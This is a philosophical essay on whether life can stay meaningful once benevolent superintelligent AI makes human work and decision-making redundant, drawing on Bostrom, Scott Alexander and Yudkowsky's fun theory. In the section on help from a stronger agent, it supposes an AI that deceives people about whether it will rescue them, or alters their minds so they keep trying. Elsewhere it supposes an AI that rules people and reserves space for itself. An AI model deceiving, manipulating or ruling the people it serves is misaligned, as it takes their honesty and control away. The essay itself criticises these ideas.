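Pleasure is the easiest thing to supply. Machines could keep everyone in bliss by acting directly on the brain. Bostrom thinks people dismiss this too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and he suspects that pleasure may be the most important single good. But many people would regard constant bliss with no basis in their lives as a kind of cheating.

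They might be happier with what Bostrom calls experience texture, where pleasure comes with rich mental content, such as understanding a proof or contemplating a great painting. People have often imagined heaven this way, as the joyful contemplation of God. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks, as Bostrom does, whether people who lived for a billion years would run out of art. They might, though they could learn to appreciate finer differences. Bostrom also points out that some pleasures don't depend on novelty, so a cup of tea on your two-hundredth birthday may be as good as one a century earlier.

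So far people have only received things. Bostrom next adds activity for its own sake, such as walking the dog. A machine can't do this for you, because there is no result for it to deliver. But a walk may not be challenging, and some people want to strive for something and risk failing.

Bostrom proposes artificial purpose for people who have nothing they need to do. An artificial purpose is a goal that someone sets up in order to have something to do, and his example is golf. Such goals are close to games in Suits's sense, with rules that forbid using machines as a shortcut. He says people could set up such goals throughout their lives.

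Bostrom's remaining answer is for people who aren't satisfied with a goal they made up and want a purpose that other people or something larger than themselves place on them.

### A climb for somebody else's sake

Alexander illustrates how one person could give another such a purpose. Suppose Anna pledges to be sad unless her friend Ben climbs Everest. If she can't make herself sad by willpower, she has a machine alter her brain. Ben cares about Anna, so he now has to climb the mountain to keep her from being sad. Anna benefits too, because she has made a difference to Ben by giving him something to do. In Bostrom's more abstract version, one person wants another's preferences satisfied, and the second prefers that the first do a certain thing himself. Bostrom admits that his version is "a little bit hokey", and Alexander calls this sort of solution gimmicky.

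Ben's purpose is real in one sense. Once the machine has altered Anna, she really will be miserable unless he climbs, and her misery gives a friend as good a reason to act as any other misery would. But his purpose is also artificial, because Anna created the need so that Ben would have something to do.

The problem with the scheme is that it adds no value beyond whatever the climb and the friendship are worth in themselves. Suppose Anna's contentment was worth ten units before the pledge. The pledge puts all ten at risk, and the climb secures them again. Ben has made a difference of ten, but he and Anna together have only restored what she already had. Similarly, if a man lights a fire so that his friend the fireman can rescue somebody, the fireman really does save a life, but we would rather the man had not lit the fire.

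Ben could also help Anna without climbing. A machine that can make her sad can presumably make her content again, so the quickest way to help is to persuade her to have the change undone. If she refuses, he does need to climb, but a good friend would wonder why she is keeping herself unhappy for his benefit. Some parents already do something similar. If a father will be wretched unless his daughter becomes a surgeon, she has a real reason to study medicine, but she may wish he hadn't given it to her.

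The case is stronger when nobody arranges the need. Alexander suggests a sporting competition a whole community cares about, such as the football World Cup. Fans support their team because they want those players to win, not to give the players a purpose, and a team of robots in the same shirts wouldn't satisfy them. Ruth's actors are in the same position if the town looks forward to the spring play. Their neighbours want to see them in it and would prefer them to a machine, even if the machine performed flawlessly and the baker forgot his lines.

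This purpose lasts only as long as people continue to want other people. Bostrom's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who still prefers discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but doesn't feel that way about all of her friends. Bostrom wonders whether the dislike of artificial companions is a prejudice of his generation. If that dislike fades, friends could become redundant much as typists did, though the change would be slower and more painful.

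### Ritual, the dead and promises

Bostrom's better example is traditions that require people to take part themselves. He says a community that stopped observing its rituals and built robots to perform them would not have continued the tradition. Alexander adds that nobody can send a robot to fast for him on Yom Kippur. He also imagines a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do.

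A machine can't do what is needed here because the aim includes who does it. A machine can keep the grave tidier than her grandson can, but it can't fulfill the aim that her grandson tend the grave. Nobody invented that aim to keep him busy. This kind of purpose survives even deep redundancy, because no improvement in the machine would let it take his place.

Some promises work in the same way. If Ruth promises to repay a loan, she keeps her word even if her bank makes the payment for her. But if she promises a dying friend that she will visit his widow on Sundays, she breaks the promise by sending a machine, however charming. People could keep making promises like this for as long as they wanted things from specific people. But if Ruth asked friends to extract promises from her because her Sundays were empty, she would be in the same position as Anna and Ben.

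Most people think a promise to a dying person binds whoever made it, even though the dead, like the grandmother and the friend, will never know whether it was kept. People believed this long before any machine threatened their usefulness, which is some evidence that they aren't making the duty up to fill their time.

The people who keep a tradition decide what counts as taking part, and they sometimes accept machines. Tibetan Buddhists have long let streams turn prayer wheels, and some now use electric motors. Greenberg says a couple would be disappointed to learn that an AI had written their friend's wedding speech. Their grandchildren may not mind such a speech, just as few people now mind a printed birthday card.

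Alexander raises a different doubt about religion, that very intelligent people might discover which religion is true, if any is. If none is, people would have nothing to worship, and if one is, churchgoing could become a routine duty like paying taxes. He also asks how people with no unmet needs could pray. But many prayers give thanks or praise without asking for anything, and people with every need met would have more to be thankful for. His first point is more serious for believers who value faith because it goes beyond what they can know.

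Bostrom expects ritual to be one of many "quiet" or "subtle" values that people would come to notice. Disease and injustice now obscure these values, as the sun obscures the stars during the day. With those problems gone, people could rightly care more about beauty, their ancestors, or the shape of their lives as a whole.

The analogy assumes that the lesser values already exist and only need to be noticed. But people with nothing serious to do may instead exaggerate trifles. Louis XIV kept his great nobles at Versailles with little share in government, and they fought bitterly over which ladies could sit on a stool in the queen's presence. They were sensitive to fine distinctions, but few of us would say they had discovered how much stools matter. Bostrom would need a way to tell discoveries of value from exaggerations caused by idleness. One test is whether people who also have serious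 things to do care about the matter. Visiting graves passes this test because busy people do it, whereas they rarely quarrel over stools.

### A meaning that needs no results

A person could have many small purposes like these and still ask what her life is for. Bostrom answers with a theory that he calls meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose. A purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

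1. It is encompassing for that person.
2. The person has strong reason to embrace it.
3. The reason comes from "a context of justification that is external" to the person's mundane existence.

The first condition rules out purposes too small to shape a life. Ruth's uncle loves his Thursday cards, but they don't affect the rest of his week. The second rules out absorbing projects that nobody has much reason to take up, such as memorising old telephone directories. The third requires a reason from beyond a person's everyday affairs, which is why the purpose is called "transcendental". A man who spends thirty years paying off his debts has an encompassing purpose and a strong reason for it, but the reason arises within those affairs. A nun who gives her life to prayer and a campaigner against slavery meet the third condition because their reasons lie in God and in justice.

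Ruth's son is a difficult case for the third condition. Raising him shapes most of her days, and she has every reason to do it, but he is as much a part of her everyday existence as anything could be. If she thought of motherhood as a calling from God, she would clearly meet the condition. Yet it would be odd if her life then had a meaning while the life of an atheist who cared for her own son in exactly the same way had none. Bostrom could reply that a child matters whoever his mother is, so the reason to care for him is external after all, but then the condition excludes much less than it first seemed to.

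The definition doesn't require that a person succeed, or that nobody else could have done the job, so redundant people can satisfy it. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, by contrast, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would fall short of that, but asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good. Utopia would contain far more good to love than the present world does.

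A person who produces little can still have something important. If two old men can no longer leave their beds, and one delights in his neighbours' successes and the blackbird outside while the other resents them all, the first has something important that the second lacks, though neither produces much.

But love of the good normally includes a readiness to act. If Ruth watched someone rob her neighbour and did nothing, we would doubt that she loved justice. In a world without robbers she might be just as ready to help, but no one, including Ruth, would ever find out. Bostrom also assumes that people can alter their emotions, so they could acquire a love of goodness by taking a pill. In the podcast interview he describes purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time. A love that took no effort might be excellent, but it's hard to see how it could be a purpose, and his theory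 defines meaning as a purpose.

Hammerton finds the theory worth considering but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its competitors. Bostrom shows that people could have highly meaningful lives in utopia on at least one plausible theory, but he gives someone who holds Metz's view no reason to change her mind.

Hammerton also complains that Bostrom gives no account of how much each kind of good contributes to a life. Without one, we can't tell whether intense pleasure and beauty would make up for any loss of meaning in utopia, as Bostrom suggests they might. Hammerton imagines him replying that technical value theory was not the aim of the book. That would fit the book's form, a week of lectures by a fictional version of Bostrom. According to Arena Magazine, a dean stops the last lecture before he can reveal the meaning of life. The reply is a fair defence of the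 book, but it leaves open whether to accept a less meaningful life in exchange for a more beautiful one.

We may not need exact weights if the difference is large enough. Bostrom says that ending the present world's suffering might be reason enough to want utopia, whatever else it contained. That would justify preferring his utopia to the present world, but it wouldn't justify preferring to confine freedom to art, play and private life over a world where equally capable machines ended the same suffering and took orders from people.

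*Book review* raises a more radical possibility, that people could do without purpose. Its reviewer notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and thinks this argument is stronger than Bostrom's main ones, though Bostrom mentions it only briefly. A Buddhist monk might see the end of useful work as the removal of a distraction. But monks have usually trained for years to reach that attitude, and most people would have no such training when useful work ended.

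### Sport without surprises, and other people's utopias

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Success at weightlifting depends on a lifter's body and training, and the sport is interesting partly because nobody fully understands either. If a computer could read lifters' genes, prescribe the ideal training and predict exactly how much each would lift in two years, the few people with the best genes would compete over who followed the programme most perfectly. A lifter could lose the gold medal because he missed one session to attend his mother's funeral. Team games would be harder to predict, since a gust of wind can decide a match, and Alexander concedes that forecasting the odds would do them no more harm than today's betting models do.

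He is right that knowing the result would remove some of the interest, but people often choose not to find out. A fan who has recorded a match will avoid the news all evening and still get excited watching it hours after it ended. Players could likewise agree not to consult the forecasts. Nguyen's striving players, who want the struggle more than the win, might not mind knowing the result.

It would be harder to judge which advantages in sport were unfair if people could redesign their bodies or parents could choose their children's genes. Athletes might then compete mainly by interpreting the rules. This would threaten serious competition more than casual play such as an afternoon's climbing.

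The economist Robin Hanson rejects Bostrom's question more broadly. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he would rather know what vastly more capable creatures would do in the future than what creatures like present-day people would do there. He also thinks people would be quite unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in full control of such a world for long. He finds Bostrom's values parochial because people from other times and places would have asked for honour, victory over their enemies, or descendants as numerous as the stars, and Bostrom says little about these.

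Bostrom has a partial answer to the first two points. Hammerton quotes his description of the book as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", which uses extreme conditions to show what human values consist of. Such an experiment can be informative even if the conditions never occur outside it. But the results concern only the values Bostrom put in, so the point about parochialism stands. The same point applies to the arrangement itself. The AI has kept expansion into space for itself, so a reserved domain suits people who love theatre and mountains much better than someone who wants a hundred thousand descendants spread across the galaxy.

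### Zones without rescue

Some people would say that climbing Everest matters only if they could die on it. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines of utopia don't operate, so anyone who falls into a crevasse there has to get out or die. Alexander likes these remarks better than anything else in the book and wishes Bostrom had developed them. He then asks about a climber who falls and, as she lies dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants the machines to save her.

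A climber, Ruth, could agree with the AI beforehand on a word that would always bring help. She would then be in danger only from accidents that killed her outright or left her unable to speak. That risk is real, but if she wanted to rely wholly on herself, she might still feel that help was always available. The alternative is a zone where no word brings help. If she called out there, the AI would hear her and could save her in seconds, but it would let her die because of an agreement she had signed that morning.

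Defenders of the stricter zone would say that she chose it freely and that rescuing her would cheat every other climber of the danger they came for. They could add that disabled people and their advocates have long argued for the dignity of risk, which means that respecting people includes letting them take chances. But letting someone take a chance is different from holding her to it when she begs to stop. If an adult Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, a good doctor will respect the refusal even if the patient dies. If the patient changes his mind and asks for blood, the doctor will give it despite the form he signed. A person's clear wishes about her own life now seem to outweigh her earlier ones.

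A rescue service could also be imperfect. Mountain rescuers today may need hours to reach a climber, and they can't always fly in a storm. The AI could keep its fastest machines out of the valley and leave rescue to human volunteers. If Ruth called for help, people would come, perhaps too late. She would face real danger, but nobody would stand by and ignore her. The AI would still have chosen to be far away, but it would have done so before anyone was hurt, for the sake of all the climbers who wanted it to stay away.

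Her son didn't choose any of this, and he would lose his mother just as completely in a zone adults had set up to make their lives more meaningful. Parents climb dangerous mountains today, and most people let them, but those parents can't get a safe version by asking. Ruth would have to tell an eight-year-old that she had turned down the machine that could bring her home. She might well decide to wait until he had grown up.

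### Useless people and ruled people

The AI would also decide where the valley began and whether Ruth could waive rescue, so she would be as subordinate there as anywhere else. Alexander thinks questions like this would remain open however rich people became, so politics could give people meaning even in a deep utopia. He observes that many philosophers have counted politics among the highest human activities, and that Bostrom barely discusses it.

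Bostrom says in the podcast interview that he set aside the problems of controlling AI and governing its use to ask what comes after them. He is entitled to do that, but it makes his examples less informative about the arrangement. His golfer, and Ben on his way up Everest, live among machines that do what people ask. If the same machines ruled them kindly, both could pursue the same purposes as before, and by that measure neither would have lost anything. The golfer would still have the same eighteen holes to play, and Anna would be just as sad if Ben turned back.

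Bostrom discusses in detail what people would do if nobody needed them, but says much less about what they would lose if they no longer ruled. He does include politicians among the workers people might prefer to be human, but a town can want a human mayor for her speeches and her handshake while an AI makes all the decisions.

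## Real challenge and steering one's own future

Anna's pledge gives Ben a reason to climb Everest, but it doesn't make the result depend on him. Suppose a kind AI wants him to reach the top, and calms the wind and firms up the snow as much as needed. Ben still has his purpose and arrives exhausted, but he would have arrived however badly he climbed. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people insulated in this way have lost something important, whether or not they know it.

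Yudkowsky argued this in a series of essays in December 2008 and January 2009 on what would make a good future worth living in, a subject he calls fun theory. In *Fun Theory*, a short description of the series, he asks how much fun there is in the universe and whether people would ever run out of it. By fun he means more than enjoyment, and the theory is about what ought to be fun. When Toby Ord questioned the word in a comment, Yudkowsky replied that a man would be having more fun if the woman he loved was real than if she was a puppet that felt nothing, even if his brain was in exactly the same state in both cases.

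He offers little proof. When a commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* complained that the essays were wish lists, he answered that he knew no way to argue about basic values except by describing cases that bring out people's preferences. So we have to judge fun theory case by case, by asking whether we would want the same things.

### Work worth keeping

Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for anyone trying to imagine a world where people might want to live. In one item, from the essay *High Challenge*, he observes that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. If players wanted only gold and points, the perfect game would be a screen that always showed they had won. He would remove drudgery to make room for harder and better work, rather than abolish work altogether.

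This resembles Suits's account of games, but a golfer always has an easier way to get the ball into the hole, and playing golf means not using it. Yudkowsky wants challenges whose result matters to people and that leave them no easier way to get it. He warns in the list that offering someone a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if she never uses it. This doesn't seem to bother golfers, since nobody thinks less of a putt because the player could have picked the ball up. The warning is more convincing for difficulties that people didn't take up as a game. A student who has spent a year trying to prove a theorem may lose heart on learning that the proof is in the library, because she wanted to find out whether the theorem was true.

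He also doesn't want to preserve every real difficulty. He says that someone who had worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years should buy one if an alien offered it for thirty dollars, because a single patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the research. The challenges worth keeping are therefore those in which nobody suffers badly while people struggle. Many of these, such as winning back a friend or getting a shy boy to speak on stage, are in the reserved domains.

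*Complex Novelty* (2008) adds that a challenge should teach people something. Yudkowsky begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who lives inside a computer and has altered his mind so that he loves woodwork. Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, partly because the latest leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the earlier ones.

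Yudkowsky argues that clever people need not run out of fun sooner than stupid ones, even if learning uses some of it up. He thinks a problem is fun when it is hard enough to occupy a mind but not so hard that the mind can't learn from it. As people learn, some problems become too easy, but others that used to be impossible come within reach. A chimpanzee will never tire of solving a Rubik's Cube, because the puzzle is too hard for it to solve even once.

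Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver function to suggest that the supply of new insights has no end. For each number N, the function gives the largest number of steps that a simple computing machine with N internal states can run before it stops. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No single program can compute all the values, because it could then be used to determine whether any given machine ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Each larger machine may therefore require a new idea. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. Nobody had proved the value for five states when he wrote, but an online group that included many amateurs did so in 2024.

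A commenter asked why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making another table leg. The question is fair, because novelty alone doesn't make a task worth doing. It isn't always necessary either. Ruth's uncle learned everything his Thursday card game could teach him decades ago, and he sees no reason to move on. It is more plausible that a whole life with nothing new to learn would be a poor one.

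The list also says life should not be a string of episodes without long-term consequences: "playing one really great video game after another, does not make a life story". One reader replied that players can carry lessons from one game to the next and can compete or cooperate, so the games needn't be disconnected episodes. In any case, Yudkowsky is asking for consequences that last in people's own lives. When the baker changed his mind about the procession, his brother stopped speaking to him, which will affect both men for years and make no difference to history. The arrangement can allow consequences like that, so this demand doesn't support the claim that people need a share in the authorship of history.

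*31 Laws of Fun* also observes that people once lived in bands of around fifty and had some real control over what their band did, whereas almost nobody today could argue Congress out of a bad decision. By this measure, Ruth on her festival committee is better off than Marta, who voted for sixty years without her vote ever deciding a result.

*Living By Your Own Strength* contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, with modern people, who depend on things they don't understand and couldn't make, according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*. Civilisation needs specialists for now, but Yudkowsky thinks a richer future could reverse the trend. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out that when a tap breaks, we call a plumber and don't brood over our lost self-reliance. People mostly want to do the things that matter to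 them and are glad of help with the rest, so help becomes a problem when it extends to the things that matter to them.

### Two dangers in being helped

*Free to Optimize* (2009) begins with the legal principle of *stare decisis*, under which courts follow earlier decisions. Yudkowsky was struck to learn that its purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. He had assumed it was about respect for the past. On this view, judges provide stable conditions in which people can improve their own lives, rather than trying to make the world perfect.

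He describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future, at least well enough to see some relation between one's actions and what happens. Anyone who helps a person also steers that person's future, in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't foresee everything, so they leave people plenty to do for themselves, but a superintelligence might leave them nothing to do.

Yudkowsky sees two dangers in help from a much stronger agent:

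- The help may be so strong that it cuts the link between a person's choices and the outcome she wants.
- People may believe the help to be so reliable that they stop trying.

Some children of very rich parents stop trying. With a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, they still have things to do, but they no longer want to do any of them badly enough. A superintelligent helper could pretend that it wouldn't rescue people, so that they kept trying. Yudkowsky says this kind of pretence didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank when banks were taking risks in the hope of a rescue. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly. But people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do, and an AI that respected this wish wouldn't deceive them. It could also alter people so that they kept trying however safe they felt, though Yudkowsky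 would rather change their surroundings first.

He mentions a claim that animals would rather reward themselves than have a keeper do it, but admits he can't tell whether it is a real finding. Experimenters have found something similar. In 1963 Glen Jensen reported that rats would press a lever for food even with a full dish of the same food beside them, and other species have since done the same, though house cats mostly eat from the dish. At most this suggests that some animals like to work for their food, and the rats may just have been exploring.

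### A million dollars, given in two ways

The danger of cutting the link is harder to see, and Yudkowsky explains it with an example about money. An AI wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it hands him $250 and leaves. He seems to have made 99.975 per cent of the money. But if he had been going to spend the year in bed, the AI would have predicted that and given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to how much he ended up with.

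Another AI gives him $1,000,000, regardless of how much he will earn, and leaves. He works just as hard and ends up with $1,999,750. This AI gave him four thousand times as much, yet Yudkowsky thinks it interfered less with his life, because every dollar he earned made him a dollar richer.

The top-up leaves the man with his earnings or 1,000,000, whichever is larger, while the outright gift leaves him with his earnings plus 1,000,000.

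| He earns (e) | Total with the top-up | Total with the outright gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,751 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,751 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If an AI tops up a man's income to a million dollars, earning an extra dollar below that level leaves his total unchanged, because the AI gives him a dollar less. If it gives him the money outright, each extra dollar he earns leaves him a dollar better off. The outright gift is larger, and it also leaves him more freedom, in the sense that his own conduct has more effect on the outcome. Some welfare benefits have the same fault as the top-up, since the government withdraws a dollar of benefit for each dollar a claimant earns. One commenter preferred an unconditional income for everyone, which works like the outright gift.

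But the outright gift, while leaving someone free to steer his own future, does nothing about the danger that he will stop trying. It may increase that danger by giving him less reason to steer. A man with a million dollars in the bank knows he could add to it by working, but may decide not to bother. The heirs with trust funds are in the same position.

Someone could also object that the $250 left the man perfectly free, because the AI had gone and he would have had only $250 if he had stopped working the next morning. Yudkowsky replies that an AI which can predict a man this well has responded to his decision before he makes it, so we should ask what it would have given him had it predicted a different decision. This reply is weaker if the AI's predictions are unreliable. If he breaks his leg in March and the AI hadn't foreseen it, he really will be poorer.

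### When the helper's reasons matter

Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that gives the man $1,000,000 because it wants him to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift and the final sum are the same as before, but this AI would have made up the difference if he had earned less, so he again doesn't control his own future. An imaginary opponent in *Free to Optimize* finds this alarming and asks how an AI can help people if they care about how it reasons, and not just about its actions and their results.

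Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes care only about the result, as with a cure for cancer, and sometimes also care how they got there. If people don't want a stronger agent to steer them too closely, an AI that serves them has to respect that wish, however awkward that is. "My utility function is not up for grabs", he writes, meaning that nobody else gets to decide what he values. He adds that the AI's reasoning affects what it does, since an AI that wasn't aiming at a million dollars would hardly have given the man exactly $250.

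Ordinary people care whether their successes are real, too. Suppose a man finally wins at cards, then learns that his friends stacked the deck for him. He would feel cheated of his win, even though an honest shuffle could have dealt him the same hand.

A commenter suggested more simply that people care about what the AI would have done if they had worked harder or less hard. This version seems better because it describes the preference without looking inside the AI's mind. Under one AI's policy the total rises with the man's earnings, while under the other's it stays fixed. Pettit's account of domination also depends on more than what a ruler actually does, but he asks what the ruler could do at will, whereas Yudkowsky asks what the helper would do.

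### Better rules and no further meddling

Yudkowsky's solution is help that doesn't adapt to individuals. He says people will pray to anything that resembles a god, but they don't pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes. They know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and use it. A superintelligence could likewise give people a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough to plan their lives around, and then stop interfering. He thinks any alternative should be at least as good, but doesn't claim this is the best possible kind of help. Later that month, in *31 Laws of Fun*, he added that the rules should be the same for everyone.

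He thinks modern law fails this test because nobody can know all of it. In a comment he suggested that one person should be able to read the complete law in a month, with eight hours' sleep a night. Another commenter doubted that rules that improved life could be as simple as gravity, and feared that people would be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them.

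If the AI really stopped interfering, it would make only one enormous decision, setting the rules at the start. People would then shape their own history within those rules, as they now do within the laws of physics. Ruth's great-grandchildren could decide whether to mine Europa, unless a rule forbade it. The proposal therefore largely answers the sandbox objection, although the essay was not written to answer it.

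But stable rules aren't enough to keep the link between choice and outcome. Anyone could understand and rely on the rule "Everyone will have at least a million dollars", yet it has the same effect as the top-up. The level of the guarantee also matters. If it were $10,000, a woman who earned $50,000 would gain the full value of every extra dollar she earned. A low guarantee against the worst outcomes leaves people nearly all their power to steer their own futures.

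The most painful objection to fixed rules is that they would permit tragedies which a benevolent AI could easily prevent. Suppose the rules say that wounds heal within a week but the drowned stay dead, and Ruth's son falls through the ice on a pond. Unlike an adult who climbs in a valley without rescue, the boy didn't choose the risk, and an AI that let him drown for the sake of consistency would be monstrous. But the AI could have made it a rule that machines pull out anyone who is drowning. Swimmers could rely on that rule as they rely on gravity, and it would still be up to them whether they learned to swim well.

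C. S. Lewis made a similar defence of God in *The Problem of Pain* (1940). He argued that free will would mean nothing if a wooden beam turned soft whenever somebody tried to use it as a weapon, so free people need a world where matter behaves consistently. Yudkowsky presents fun theory partly as a reply to such defences. He can agree that people need consistent laws of nature and still say that the present ones are far too cruel. In *31 Laws of Fun* he suggests that someone who touches a hot stove might get a painful blister, but nobody should spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they glanced away for two seconds. He would also relax protection as people became more capable. By the time they can build a dangerous device unaided, they should know what it does, and stopping them may be too much interference.

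Other tragedies are harder to prevent by rule. If Ruth neglected her son, somebody would have to decide what counted as neglect, and a wise judge would want to know a lot about the two of them. An AI that weighed every family's case in that much detail would be the meddling god Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, but one that applied a crude rule would take some children from good homes and leave others in bad ones. Human courts have the same difficulty, but they know too little about most families to steer them closely.

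Someone must also choose the rules, and could choose badly. Courts that follow precedent repeat their mistakes along with their good decisions. The United States Supreme Court approved racial segregation in 1896 and didn't reject it in schools until 1954. If nobody could change the AI's rules, a mistake like that would last forever. If the AI could change them at will, people would still be subordinate to it, even if it never changed them. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that the AI had devised.

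People could have such choices if they could amend the rules by a large majority and after a long delay, as many countries amend their constitutions. The rules would be stable enough to plan around, and people would share in deciding them. People could also make the rules worse, and a benevolent AI would have to accept that.

### Growing out of the sandbox

Another solution is for people to slowly grow into Minds, as Yudkowsky hopes they will. People who could follow the AI's reasoning could check its decisions and eventually take part in them. He thinks people should gain intelligence fast enough to make sense of everything they have learned, but slowly enough to get used to being smarter. He admits in *Complex Novelty* that this would be a little sad, because people would have to leave each stage of life after exploring only a tiny fraction of it.

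In the comments on *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky responded to the worry that the first people to become Minds would overshadow the rest. He said that a single power in charge of the world could fence off anyone who grew too fast, or slow down time for them. Slowing time might be possible if people's minds ran on computers. Suppose Tomasz gains two units of ability in each year he experiences, and Ruth gains one. If his time ran at half speed, he would experience five years in ten calendar years, and each of them would gain ten units. They would stay level without either having to learn at an unnatural pace.

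They might find it hard to talk to each other, though. A later commenter argued that people would care a lot about how fast their time ran, and that society would split into groups living at different speeds. Some people would also start ahead and stay ahead. The commenter thought that raising everyone to the same level would be no better, since nobody could then stand out except by luck or earlier fame. The commenter proposed instead creating many new people who cared little about status. This would give the ambitious an audience, but that seems a poor reason to create anyone. The commenter who first raised the problem thought it odd to limit one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for someone that intelligent.

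Being less clever than someone else isn't a disaster in itself. *31 Laws of Fun* attributes part of the trouble to people having to compare themselves with six billion others, when their ancestors knew roughly fifty people. Ruth can be the best director in her town even if far better ones work elsewhere. Small communities would protect her pride, but they wouldn't stop far more intelligent people from governing her.

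Yudkowsky's remedies would stop them, but they require a power that can fence people off or slow their time, and that power would rule everyone. It might step down once the people alive at the start had grown up, as a guardian does. But if children kept being born with ordinary human minds, some people would always need protection from the rest. Without such a power, the first people to grow could rule the others, and Ruth might reasonably trust a benevolent AI more than an ambitious neighbour with a mind like the AI's.

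She might also not want to grow at all. She likes finding a play difficult, and she might not like the version of herself who found it easy. Her son could decide differently, and in two hundred years he might be one of the Minds that decide what she is allowed to do.

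## Whether a meaningful life must make a difference

If Ruth's son became a Mind and ruled over her, she would be in much the same position as nearly everyone who has ever lived. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born, and hardly any of them had a say in the large decisions of their time. A woman who kept goats in Anatolia under the emperor Hadrian, for example, might have raised four children and buried two others. She would never have voted, and may not have known the emperor's name. Premise 1 of the sandbox objection claims that Ruth needs a share in the authorship of history, but it is hard to see why if this woman's life was meaningful without one.

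### The people who never shaped history

An objector could point out that the goat-keeper's children would have gone hungry without her, whereas nobody will go hungry if Ruth stays in bed. This is a real difference between ordinary lives in the past and ordinary lives under the arrangement, but the objection is about redundancy. The children needed their mother to provide milk, which she could do without a say in imperial policy, so the case does not support a premise about authorship.

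The objector could say instead that people in the past, like Marta, at least belonged to a people that governed itself, but very few did. Anatolia belonged to Rome, and even in democratic Athens women and slaves had no vote. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, and Switzerland did not do so until 1971.

A determined objector will accept this and say that all those lives still lacked something. A shepherd who never learned to read could have a deeply meaningful life and still miss out on Homer. Since premise 1 is only about a fully meaningful life, examples from history can't refute it outright. But they do raise the question of whether what these people lacked was meaning. In 1960, a Swiss woman couldn't vote, while her brother could. The law wronged her, and she had every reason to be angry. But few people who knew them both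 would have said that having the vote made his life more meaningful than hers.

A last answer is that even poor people could always, in principle, rise to positions of influence, whereas under the arrangement nobody could, however gifted or lucky. Joan of Arc was a farmer's daughter, and at about seventeen she rode with the French army to relieve Orléans. In his *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard* (1751), Thomas Gray wonders whether some villager's grave holds a person who could have been a Milton or a Cromwell if he hadn't been poor, though he adds that poverty also kept such people from committing a Cromwell's crimes.

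For most serfs, though, the way up was closed in practice. An opening also probably adds little to the life of someone who never wants to use it. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see, and gladly stays. The lock makes him less free but doesn't make the conversation any worse. So this answer holds for people who would have tried to rise, and perhaps for parents, who may mind more about what is closed to their children than to themselves. For everyone else, it concerns freedom more than meaning.

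### Wanting it, and its being worth wanting

Philosophers who write about meaning in life disagree on what it requires, so it is worth asking what their theories say about Ruth.

In the last chapter of *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor uses Sisyphus as an example of a life that seems meaningless. The gods condemned Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor supposes that they later take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to push stones more than anything else. The stone still rolls back, but Sisyphus now spends eternity doing what he wants. Taylor also imagines that the stones stay at the top and form a beautiful temple. That would give the work a point, but once Sisyphus had finished, he would have nothing left to do except look at the temple. Taylor concludes that meaning comes from a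 person's own will to do what he is doing.

If a life is meaningful when it gives a person what she wants, Ruth's life passes, because she wants to direct plays and bring up her son. But this test may be too easy. Egan's Peer also passes, because he wants to make table legs, and an AI could satisfy anyone who longed to shape history by changing what he longed for. Most of us would think such a man had lost something, which suggests that getting what we want isn't enough for a meaningful life.

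In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that people find meaning when they love things that are worthy of love and engage with them actively. Taylor does not require that the things be worthy. On Wolf's account, Sisyphus with his injection does not find meaning, because pushing a stone is not worth loving. A bored surgeon may not find it either, because she doesn't love her valuable work. Ruth loves the theatre and her son, both are worth loving, and she spends her days on them. Wolf's account doesn't require her to be the best at what she does or to affect anyone beyond the town.

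An objector could reply that a play staged where people have no say in the laws is worth less than one staged in a free country. Wolf can't easily rule this out, because she admits she has no theory of what makes things worthwhile. But the objector has to show that plays lose worth when someone else makes the laws, and the reply only assumes it. Shakespeare wrote for audiences who had no vote and under a censor who could ban his work.

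Thaddeus Metz's theory is the most demanding. According to his *Meaning in Life* (2013), a life has more meaning the more a person directs her reason positively towards the fundamental conditions of human existence, which are roughly those that account for much else in human life. For example, Nelson Mandela defended people's ability to choose how to live, on which most of their other activities depend. Darwin explained many facts about living things at once. Dostoevsky wrote about matters such as guilt and faith that affect the rest of experience.

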